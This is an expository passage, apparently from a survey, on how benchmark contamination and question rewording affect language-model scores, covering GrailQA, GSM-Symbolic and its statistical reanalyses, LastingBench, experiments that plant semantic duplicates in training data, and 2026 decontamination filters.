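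Other designers hold out whole databases, as the survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes. A system then has to handle tables and columns it has never seen. But query structures can still repeat, so this tests a different ability.

### Familiar, recombined and new questions

Liu and colleagues separated existing test questions that combine familiar parts in new ways from those that contain new names. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, built a similar distinction into a new benchmark, GrailQA. Its questions, like those in SimpleQuestions, are based on the Freebase knowledge graph. Gu and colleagues wanted more variety than SimpleQuestions offers, since that dataset asks for the birthplaces of more than 3,000 different people.

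A program generated logical forms, graduate students wrote a question for each one, and 6,685 paid crowd workers reworded the questions and checked each other's rewordings. A program then swapped in other names. This gave 64,331 questions from 4,969 logical forms, or about 13 for each.

Let S_q be the set of relations, classes and functions (such as counting) that question q requires, and let S_train be the set of all those that occur in training. Names don't count. A test question then belongs to one of three levels:

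- **Familiar**: S_q lies within S_train, and the question is a random draw from the same pool as the training questions.
- **Recombined**: S_q lies within S_train, but the question's logical form never occurs in training.
- **New**: at least one member of S_q is missing from S_train.

For example, the training set might have questions about who produced a show, where a show was staged and how many people a theatre holds. A recombined question could then be about theatres with at least 10,000 seats that staged a show by a certain producer. The new questions, which make up half the test, come from ten subject areas that Gu and colleagues kept out of the training set. The other two levels make up a quarter each.

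The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how well a system's answers match the correct set. A ranking system lists possible logical forms built around the names in the question and picks the best one. A generating system writes the logical form itself. Each comes in two versions, one using BERT and one using GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. QGG is a system other researchers had designed for earlier benchmarks.

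| System | Familiar | Recombined | New | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 | 58.0 |
| Ranking, GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 | 45.1 |
| Generating, BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| Generating, GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 | 18.4 |
| QGG | 40.5 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 36.7 |

Using BERT instead of GloVe raises the ranking system's score on new questions by 22 points and the generating system's by 26, but makes little difference on familiar questions. A benchmark with a random split would have contained only familiar questions, so its users would have concluded that BERT adds almost nothing. In an example Gu and colleagues give from American football, one of the unseen areas, the question was which home games the Oakland Raiders played. The version with BERT found the right relation, while the version with GloVe chose one about stadiums that it had seen in training.

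QGG and the generating system with BERT have almost the same overall score, but the generating system scores 13 points higher on familiar questions and QGG scores 7 points higher on new ones.

Two of the five systems did slightly better on new questions than on recombined ones, which is odd if less familiar questions are harder. The questions at each level may also differ in other ways. All the systems did much worse when a question involved more relations, and a new question may involve only one relation, while a recombined question needs several parts to combine. Comparing two systems at the same level is therefore safer than comparing one system's scores across levels.

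### A template classifier on another benchmark

Researchers can also test a system on a benchmark from a different source. In *Template-Based Question Answering Using Recursive Neural Networks*, Athreya, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a template classifier on LC-QuAD, a set of 5,000 questions about the knowledge graph DBpedia. A program generated these questions from 38 query templates, and people then corrected and reworded them. The 14 most common templates cover more than 80% of the questions.

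The classifier predicted the right template for 82.8% of LC-QuAD questions but only 61.8% of questions in QALD-7, which comes from a series of annual competitions. The right template was among its top two predictions for 94.5% of LC-QuAD questions and 78.6% of QALD-7 questions.

The classifier still chooses from the same list of templates, so this experiment doesn't hold any out. The wording of the questions changes, and the mix of templates probably does too. The 21-point drop means that much of the classifier's skill was specific to LC-QuAD, but we can't tell which of these changes caused the drop.

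The drop also had little effect on the final answers. With existing tools to fill the slots, the complete system had an F-score of 0.419 on LC-QuAD and 0.417 on QALD-7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding the right names and relations was probably so hard on both benchmarks that better template recognition made little difference.

### GSM-Symbolic: 100 questions with new names and numbers

The best-known test with refilled templates uses school mathematics. GSM8K is a set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic, with 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions. It has been public since 2021, so current language models may have seen the test questions in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the test questions into templates:

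1. They marked the names and numbers in each question as slots.
2. They set a range for each number and added conditions, for instance that the answer must be a whole number.
3. A program filled each template 50 times, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions.
4. They checked ten versions of each template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models got right.

In one question, a collection of 62 toys has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The number of bouncy balls is therefore 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The refilled versions use different numbers but the same steps.

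Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses. In a question about the cost of a phone call, an extra clause might lower the price again after 25 minutes. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that is supposed to make no difference to the answer. The table gives the results for nine of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
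|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
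| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

With new names and numbers, most of the small models lost between 6 and 12 points. GPT-4o lost almost nothing, and Llama 3 8B and o1-mini gained slightly, so the paper's statement that all models got worse is too strong. Changing only the names had much less effect than changing the numbers. Memorized answers would fit this result, since they are still right when only the names change, but harder arithmetic with the new numbers would fit it equally well.

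The columns for questions with extra clauses provide little evidence about repetition, because these questions take more work to solve. A pupil who had never seen GSM8K would probably also do worse on them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. Other researchers questioned both the size of the drops and this explanation.

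### Were the drops real?

The score on the original questions rests on only 100 items. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that such a score varies a good deal by chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its score on N questions, in percentage points, is

100 · √(p(1 − p) / N).

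For p = 0.8 and N = 100, the standard error is 4 points, so a score could easily be 8 points too high or too low. Most of the drops in the table are smaller than that. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, but they treated the original score as exact.

In a revised version of their paper, they accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that understands a question should get every version right, and one that doesn't should get every version wrong, so chance should play no part. This standard is reasonable when only the names change, but when the numbers change, even someone who understands the question can make an arithmetic mistake.

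The formula also ignores the fact that the original and refilled questions come from the same 100 templates, which makes the comparison more precise than two unrelated samples would be. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, took this into account. They reran the test on 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights, and gave each template t its own difficulty u_t:

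log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ · v + u_t.

Here v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a refilled one, so b₁ measures the effect of refilling. The effect was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so some of the drops are real. The other 12 models may also have done worse on refilled questions, but 100 original questions are too few to tell.

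In the first study, 21 of the 25 models scored well above their refilled average on the original questions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the models answered the same 100 questions. If the original numbers happened to be easy, every model would benefit.

### Larger numbers in the new questions

The original numbers were easier. In the toy question, the template allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so the program could never have generated the original question, which has a total of 62 and 14 bouncy balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two of the models make addition mistakes and estimated the effect on this one template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers, compared with 82.1% for the template's own ranges. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the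 whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

Długosz and colleagues found that the refilled numbers were larger across the whole dataset of 100 templates. They measured a question's load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy question has a load of about 5.1, while a version with 300 toys, including 60 blocks, 40 stuffed animals and 50 rings, has a load of about 7.6. When they added this load to their equation, the effect of refilling was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

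Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the refilled questions. For a solution with four equations, that difference would account for only about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

Długosz and colleagues reached the same conclusion about this model in their reanalysis. Larger numbers didn't explain the drop for Gemma 2 9B or for Mathstral 7B, a model trained for mathematics, and the only explanation they found was patterns learned from the training data. Phi-2's drop, however, disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it understood the questions but calculated badly.

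For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant when the worked examples in the instructions used any of four other formats. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly relied on familiar patterns, but they can't rule out that the models are simply very sensitive to format. Either way, scores on refilled questions also depend on how the worked examples are formatted.

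### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The supposedly irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The expected answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause didn't help.

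A reader could reasonably think the small kiwis matter, since the question mentions them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether such ambiguity explains the result. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones in the same style. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. For example, it rejected a clause that gave last month's price for the same item, and accepted one stating that some of the boys were siblings of some of the girls.

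The drop on the unfiltered questions was close to that in the original study. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points on the 117 questions that passed the filter, and these losses were not statistically significant.

With 117 questions, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the replication could have missed a small drop but not one of 30 points. A bigger concern is that a language model chose which questions to keep, since it may have kept the ones that are easy for language models. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop was still not significant.

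The replication presents its result as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But one of its three models was the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. That model's drop disappeared too, which improvements in models can't explain. The original drop for GPT-4o probably came mostly from ambiguous questions, although nobody can check this without the original questions.

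### LastingBench: reworded and contradictory questions

Unlike refilling a template, which changes the right answer, rewording changes only how the question is asked. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from benchmarks in which a model reads long passages from several documents. In a separate test, they changed each question to contradict the original, left the passage unchanged, and counted how often a model still gave the old answer. The models were allowed to answer that they didn't know.

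The table shows exact-match scores before and after rewording on two of the benchmarks, 2WikiMQA and HotpotQA. The last column gives the share of contradictory HotpotQA questions to which the model gave its old answer.

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 → 70 | 60 → 63 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 → 65 | 65 → 62 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | 63 → 80 | 57 → 62 | 34% |
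| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 → 52 | 60 → 53 | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 → 58 | 64 → 52 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 50 | 64 → 57 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 72 → 72 | 69 → 57 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 → 67 | 71 → 62 | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67 → 67 | 68 → 62 | – |

Rewording lowered the scores of seven of the nine models on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMQA, three models scored lower, four scored higher and two stayed the same. Fang and colleagues interpret both the drops and the old answers as signs that the models had memorized the benchmarks.

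That can't be the whole explanation, because the models that gave the old answer most often lost less from rewording than those that gave it least often. In the table, the four models with the most old answers all improved on 2WikiMQA and lost only half a point on average on HotpotQA. The four with the fewest lost 10 points on average on HotpotQA, and none of them improved on 2WikiMQA.

A simpler explanation is that some models pay little attention to the exact wording of a question. The passage still contains the old answer, so a model that just looks for the most likely answer on the topic will keep giving it. Rewording the question won't lower that model's score, but the model will also give the old answer when the new wording contradicts the passage. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, but the two tests don't seem to measure the same thing.

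Memorization is more plausible for the Qwen3 models on 2WikiMQA. They scored 83, well above all the other models, but fell to 50 and 58 after rewording, below most of the others.

Fang and colleagues then changed the passages instead of the questions. They rewrote the sentences needed to answer each question so that a different answer became correct, for instance by replacing Dubai with Mars. A model that relies on memory instead of the passage will give the old answer. DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30%, the largest drop.

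Changing the answer in the passage separates reading from memory better than rewording does, but a model may be recalling ordinary facts rather than benchmark questions. Fang and colleagues also chose the rewritten passages that conflicted most with what a model would predict, and a model might treat an implausible detail, such as a city on Mars, as an error. Scores fell less when they used random replacement answers.

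### Answers that change in both directions

If rewording a question changes a model's answer, the model may have memorized the original, or its answers may depend on the wording for other reasons. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual answers to explain the change in average score. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several rewordings of each question in four benchmarks, discarded those too similar to the original, and checked automatically in two ways that the meaning was the same. They then tested 13 models with settings that remove random variation, so that only the wording could change the answer.

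The average score over all wordings was usually within 5 points of the original score, and the largest difference was 7.3. Individual answers changed much more. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.2 on the original questions and 53.0 when a question counted as correct if the model got most of its wordings right. The score rose by only 3.8 points, but the result changed on 22% of the questions, with about 13% going from wrong to right and about 9% from right to wrong.

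If a model is sensitive to wording but the original wording has no special advantage, gains and losses should roughly cancel out, though not exactly in a small test. Suppose a test has 200 questions and rewording changes the result on 40 of them. The difference between gains and losses then has a standard deviation of about √40, or 6 questions, which is 3 percentage points. Chance alone could therefore move the score by about 6 points, or two standard deviations, in either direction. Several of the HotpotQA changes in LastingBench are about that size, while the Qwen3 drops on 2WikiMQA are far larger.

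On GSM8K, all 13 models did worse on average on the reworded questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, which chance can't explain. The models may have seen the original wording in training, or it may have been clearer than the new versions. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, they agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The remaining 2% to 8% would be enough to cause a drop of a few points, although Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check didn't change their conclusions.

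The percentages of questions for which the models answered most wordings correctly suggest that these models could solve nearly all the questions they had answered correctly in the original form. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0 on the original GSM8K questions and 89.7 on average over all wordings, but it answered most wordings correctly for 93.6% of the questions. The drop in its average score comes mainly from occasional failures on single wordings. If it had only memorized answers to the original wordings, it should have failed most of the rewordings, and the 93.6% figure would have been much lower.

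The choice of wording matters more when the model is less sure of the answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, some models got up to 30% more questions right when answering any one wording correctly was enough. Part of that increase is luck, since several wordings give a model several attempts. Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning first were more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

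A model that does equally well on reworded questions may still have memorized them, because a semantic duplicate in the training data helps with any wording. Some researchers therefore deliberately train models on paraphrases of the questions and measure how much the scores rise.

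## Training models on duplicates to measure the effect

Counting repeated questions and rewording them both leave doubts about cause. Repeated questions may simply be easier than new ones, and most developers don't publish what their models trained on. Researchers can get round both problems by planting the duplicates themselves. They train one copy of a model on duplicates of certain test questions and another copy without them, then score both copies on the same questions. For a group of questions g, the effect is

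Δ_g = A_g(with duplicates) − A_g(without duplicates),

where A_g is the accuracy on that group. Both scores come from the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't produce the gap.

If researchers score only the questions they planted, the change in score, Δ, combines the effects of memorizing those questions, familiarity with the benchmark and real improvement in the skill. To help separate these effects, they can also score unplanted questions from the same benchmark and questions from a second benchmark that tests a similar skill. Memorization should raise scores only on the planted questions, familiarity should raise them on all questions from the first benchmark, and real improvement should raise them on both benchmarks.

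### Rephrased test questions

The first demonstration with reworded test questions scored only the planted ones. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used GSM8K and two other benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval, which has 164 short programming tasks. They treated each test question as follows:

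1. A strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrote it without changing the meaning.
2. A program checked whether existing detection methods, such as a search for long runs of shared words, would match the new version to the original.
3. If they did, the model tried again, up to a set number of times.

One GSM8K question is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In a reworded version, the ducks "produce" eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them. The answer is still $18, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row.

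They then trained small open models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals.

| Benchmark | 7B model before | 7B model after | 13B model before | 13B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.3 | 88.5 | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time.

The MMLU scores in the table come from models trained on reworded questions with unchanged answer options. When Yang and colleagues reworded the options too, the 7B model scored 82.0. The difference was larger with Chinese translations, where the model scored 91.1 with the options left in English and 74.3 with everything translated. Part of the gain therefore probably came from recognizing the options.

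These experiments show how much duplicates can raise a score, but not how much they usually do. The MMLU models went through the rewritten test set 16 times, which is much more exposure than a few copies on the web would give. Without a comparison to questions that weren't planted in the training data, we also can't tell how much of the rise came from memory. Some of the GSM8K gain might have come from practising any set of similar problems.

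### Why word matching missed them

Developers usually clean training data by removing text that shares a long run of words or characters with a test question. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's used runs of 50 characters. Yang and colleagues tested several detection methods on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. Searching for runs of ten shared words found none of the reworded pairs. This was expected, because the researchers had reworded the questions until word matching failed, but it shows how little rewording that takes.

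Word matching also flags questions that aren't duplicates. It matched two MMLU questions about group theory because they offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True", even though they ask about different statements.

Comparing meanings works better but needs a cutoff. A neural network turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and a program compares two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

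cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Texts with similar meanings usually score close to 1. But questions in some subjects all resemble each other, so one cutoff doesn't suit every subject. A cutoff of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the closest training items to each test question, then asked GPT-4 whether each item was a rewording. This method achieved F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99 on reworded and translated MMLU questions. In real training data, it found rewordings of 18.9% of HumanEval in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, and of 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a dataset written by an OpenAI model. Even the official training set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, contains rewordings of 79 of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems. One problem is to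 count the three-digit multiples of 11, and its counterpart is to count the three-digit numbers divisible by 11.

They left one kind of pair undecided. A GSM8K test question gives Emil's age and compares it with the ages of his father and brother. A training question does the same for Diane, Alex and Allison with different numbers. The two questions can be solved by the same method but have different answers, much like two questions made from one template.

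### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The definition of a semantic duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues use is broad enough to include such pairs. They looked for these duplicates in the data behind Olmo 3, one of the few capable language models whose developers publish their training data. They searched 1% of the text from the early stages of training and all of the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total, in three steps:

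1. They computed an embedding for every text and every test problem.
2. For each problem, they took 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, either the closest matches or a random sample from the closest 0.1%.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones it accepted.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

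The MBPP result is convincing but not very surprising. The exercises ask for things like the volume of a sphere or a dictionary sorted by value, which any large collection of code will contain even if nobody copied the test. False matches are a concern when a search checks so many candidates per problem. In a check against human labels, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs, a rate at which 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match about 99% of the time (1 − 0.955^100). But the second judge must have removed some false matches, and for about 90% of the problems the single closest match was already a duplicate, so false matches can't explain the result.

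The CodeForces figure depends more on what counts as a duplicate. Only 28% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the confirmed CodeForces pairs by type and found that 63% had different problem statements but could be solved by the same algorithm, while only 25% were close copies or paraphrases. Their instructions also let the second judge accept a training problem that gives an important insight into a major part of the test problem, which is looser than their definition that the training problem must be enough to solve the test problem. So the 76% is best read as the share of problems whose main idea appears somewhere in the training data, often in a different setting.

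An MBPP example shows how different two such problems can be. The test exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training item is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same method solves both, but a programmer has to think of counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 to use it on the test exercise.

Standard filters removed few of the pairs. The best single method, GPT-4's 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered this data, which may have removed some easy matches, so the same methods might catch more pairs in raw text. They would still miss a problem with the same solution but a different story.

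The search also found copies that any filter should have caught. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. During that stage, the model's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused that rise. If so, having half the test in the training data added at most 4.5 points, far less than the gains in the 2023 experiments. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

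### Training on half a benchmark

For their main experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the model to learn from. As a control for each benchmark, they used a different benchmark meant to test a similar skill.

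The MuSR questions are murder mysteries with two suspects. A language model writes each story from a logic tree, a diagram of the facts that point to or away from each suspect. To make duplicates, the researchers had a model write new stories from the same trees, and in some versions they also changed details that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, reordered them, or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude reworded the tasks and wrote different Python solutions.

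The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The rows marked "similar texts" give results for models trained on the non-duplicate texts with the most similar embeddings.

| Benchmark (control) | Training data | Planted half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Same tree, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
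| | Innocent suspect's details changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Reordered, replaced and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
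| | New wording and solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points both on the half of the stories the model had trained on and on the half it had never seen, while the control stayed flat. Memory of particular stories therefore can't account for the gain, which Spiesberger and colleagues count as shallow generalization.

However, the control benchmark is too hard to settle that. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. A model that had become somewhat better at solving mysteries might still fail nearly all of the ones in TrueDetective.

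The ZebraLogic results don't fit this pattern. Exact copies helped, but reworded puzzles made almost no difference, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too different from the test. The extra training may also have lowered accuracy, since training on similar texts cut the score by 14 points. Half the puzzles had been in Olmo 3's earlier training, so many in the "unseen" half were not new to the model. The control, ARC Challenge, tests science knowledge, so it provides little evidence of whether the model got better at logic.

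The MBPP results look more like ordinary learning when the exercises are reworded. Exact copies raised the score on the planted half by 16.6 points and on the other half by only 2.4, as memorization would. Reworded exercises with new solutions raised the planted half by 8.7, the other half by 7.2 and the HumanEval control by 11.7, so this gain transferred. The new solutions may have taught the model to program better in general, because Claude had to use a different approach each time and explain every line in a comment. The gain on the other half is barely larger than the margin of error of about 7 points on each score, but the HumanEval score also rose.

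### Why unseen questions can become easier

A likely reason for the MuSR result is that all the mysteries came from one generator, though the experiment did not test this. If every story gives evidence about means, motive and opportunity for two suspects, a model trained on half the stories can learn to check these three things for each suspect. That procedure also works on the other half, because the same program planned those stories. The split leaves this common structure in both halves, just as a random split of MetaQA leaves the same templates in training and test.

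The results for exact copies of MBPP fit this explanation. People wrote the exercises, and learning to flatten a list doesn't help much with finding the volume of a sphere. The ZebraLogic results fit less well, because its puzzles also share a common structure, yet training on reworded copies of one half of the puzzles didn't help with the other half.

On this reading, the MuSR gain on unseen stories may have little to do with duplicates. The training stories weren't duplicates of those in the other half, but training on them raised the score just as much there. Researchers could test this by training the model on new mysteries from the same generator. If the score rose by the same 20 points, the stories' shared structure would be enough to explain the gain, and removing duplicates from the training data wouldn't prevent it.

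The quality of Claude's solutions probably mattered too, because the model was learning how to solve these mysteries from a better solver. In a shorter version of the experiment, the model scored about 86% to 87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions and 81% to 83% when GPT-4.1 mini did.

### Planting duplicates at a realistic rate

We can learn little about ordinary training from a model trained only on duplicates, because duplicates are normally rare. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate how often they occur naturally. For a given exercise, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, so the rate is 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples.

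The researchers applied this rate to MuSR because Olmo 3's later training data appeared to contain no duplicates of it. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each. The first model saw only ordinary examples. For the second, four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries replaced 500 of the ordinary examples. The third saw exact copies of the mysteries instead of the duplicates. The table gives accuracy on the 125 other mysteries after ten passes through the data.

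| Model | Before training | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. On the planted mysteries, the two Qwen models scored 99% and 100% after training on exact copies, but only 74% and 78% after training on semantic duplicates. Models memorize the answers from exact copies and seem to learn more of the method from reworded ones, although after ten passes the two kinds of duplicates did not produce significantly different scores on the unseen mysteries for any model.

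Olmo 3's gain was less steady than it appears in the table. After five passes, the versions with and without semantic duplicates scored about the same on unseen mysteries. Over the next five, the version without duplicates fell from 57.4 to 51.0, which accounts for about half of the final gap.

The rate of 4 in 10,000 is realistic for an individual question, but planting duplicates of 125 questions at once made murder mysteries 5% of the training data. If training on any mystery from the same generator helps with the others, the relevant rate is 5%, which is very high for a single kind of puzzle. The three models also started with scores close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects. They may mainly have learned from the mysteries how to do a task that was absent from the ordinary examples.

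The experiment shows that a modest number of practice questions can raise the score on a narrow, uniform benchmark. It is weaker evidence of how much duplicates inflate the scores of leading models, which are far larger, train on far more text and may already do such tasks well. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also expect other developers' data to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's, because many developers now rewrite training text in several versions.

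### When covering the test is the aim

A model that has practised nearly everything people ask for is useful even if it does poorly on unfamiliar problems, so one could argue that developers are right to train on every common task. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid aim but say developers should then state openly that the test is no longer separate from training. They also doubt that a model with very broad practice would always do as well as one that can handle new problems.

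Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the benchmark is for. MBPP exercises resemble code that people ask models to write, so a model's score may be legitimate even after training on hundreds of them. Few people need a model to solve fictional murders like those in MuSR, so MuSR is useful mainly as a sign of general reasoning ability, and training on similar stories makes it a less reliable one.

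### How developers clean training data now

Developers in 2026 still differ in what their filters look for. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open language models and a filter that looks for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) from a benchmark question, then extends each match as far as it can. The filter gives rare sequences more weight, requires short questions to match more closely, and removes the whole document if it scores at least 0.85.

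The filter removed 88,625 documents, and no dataset had more than 0.026% of its documents match. About 85% of the matches were with MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and most were nearly exact copies. The Institute of Foundation Models says the filter won't find questions that someone has paraphrased or translated. This limitation matters because about 10 trillion tokens of the training data are synthetic, and language models often reword what they are given. The developers also searched for questions from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report, so even exact copies could inflate scores on the others.

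NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that can catch rewordings, much like the one from 2023. NVIDIA applied it to the data from the later stages of training and checked for questions from 30 benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. A program removes standard text, such as repeated instructions, from each training sample.
2. It measures shared runs of 8 and 13 words, and compares the embeddings of short sections of text.
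3. For each benchmark question, it keeps the closest candidates that pass a minimum similarity.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 decides how the two texts are related and rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4. The sample goes if the relation counts as contamination and the rating is at least 3.

The filter found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500 and for 1,254 questions in MMLU-Pro, about a tenth of that benchmark. Eight of the 30 benchmarks had no matches. Some MATH-500 problems had been translated into Chinese and changed to ask for, say, the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. The judge's instructions also define contamination to include problems with the same method but different numbers, a case Yang and colleagues had left open.

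To measure what the filter misses, NVIDIA altered every question in two benchmarks in 13 ways and counted how many altered versions the filter could match to their originals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, word matching alone found 26% of the altered questions, embeddings 61% and the judge 88%. All three together found 97% of the paraphrases, but only 74% of the versions a model had made more general.

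That last figure is the most relevant to semantic duplicates, since most of the CodeForces pairs in Olmo 3's data had different problem statements. The judge checks only the pairs that the first steps select, and two problems with the same solution but different stories may not look similar enough to be selected. NVIDIA acknowledges that the filter keeps every sample that isn't selected.

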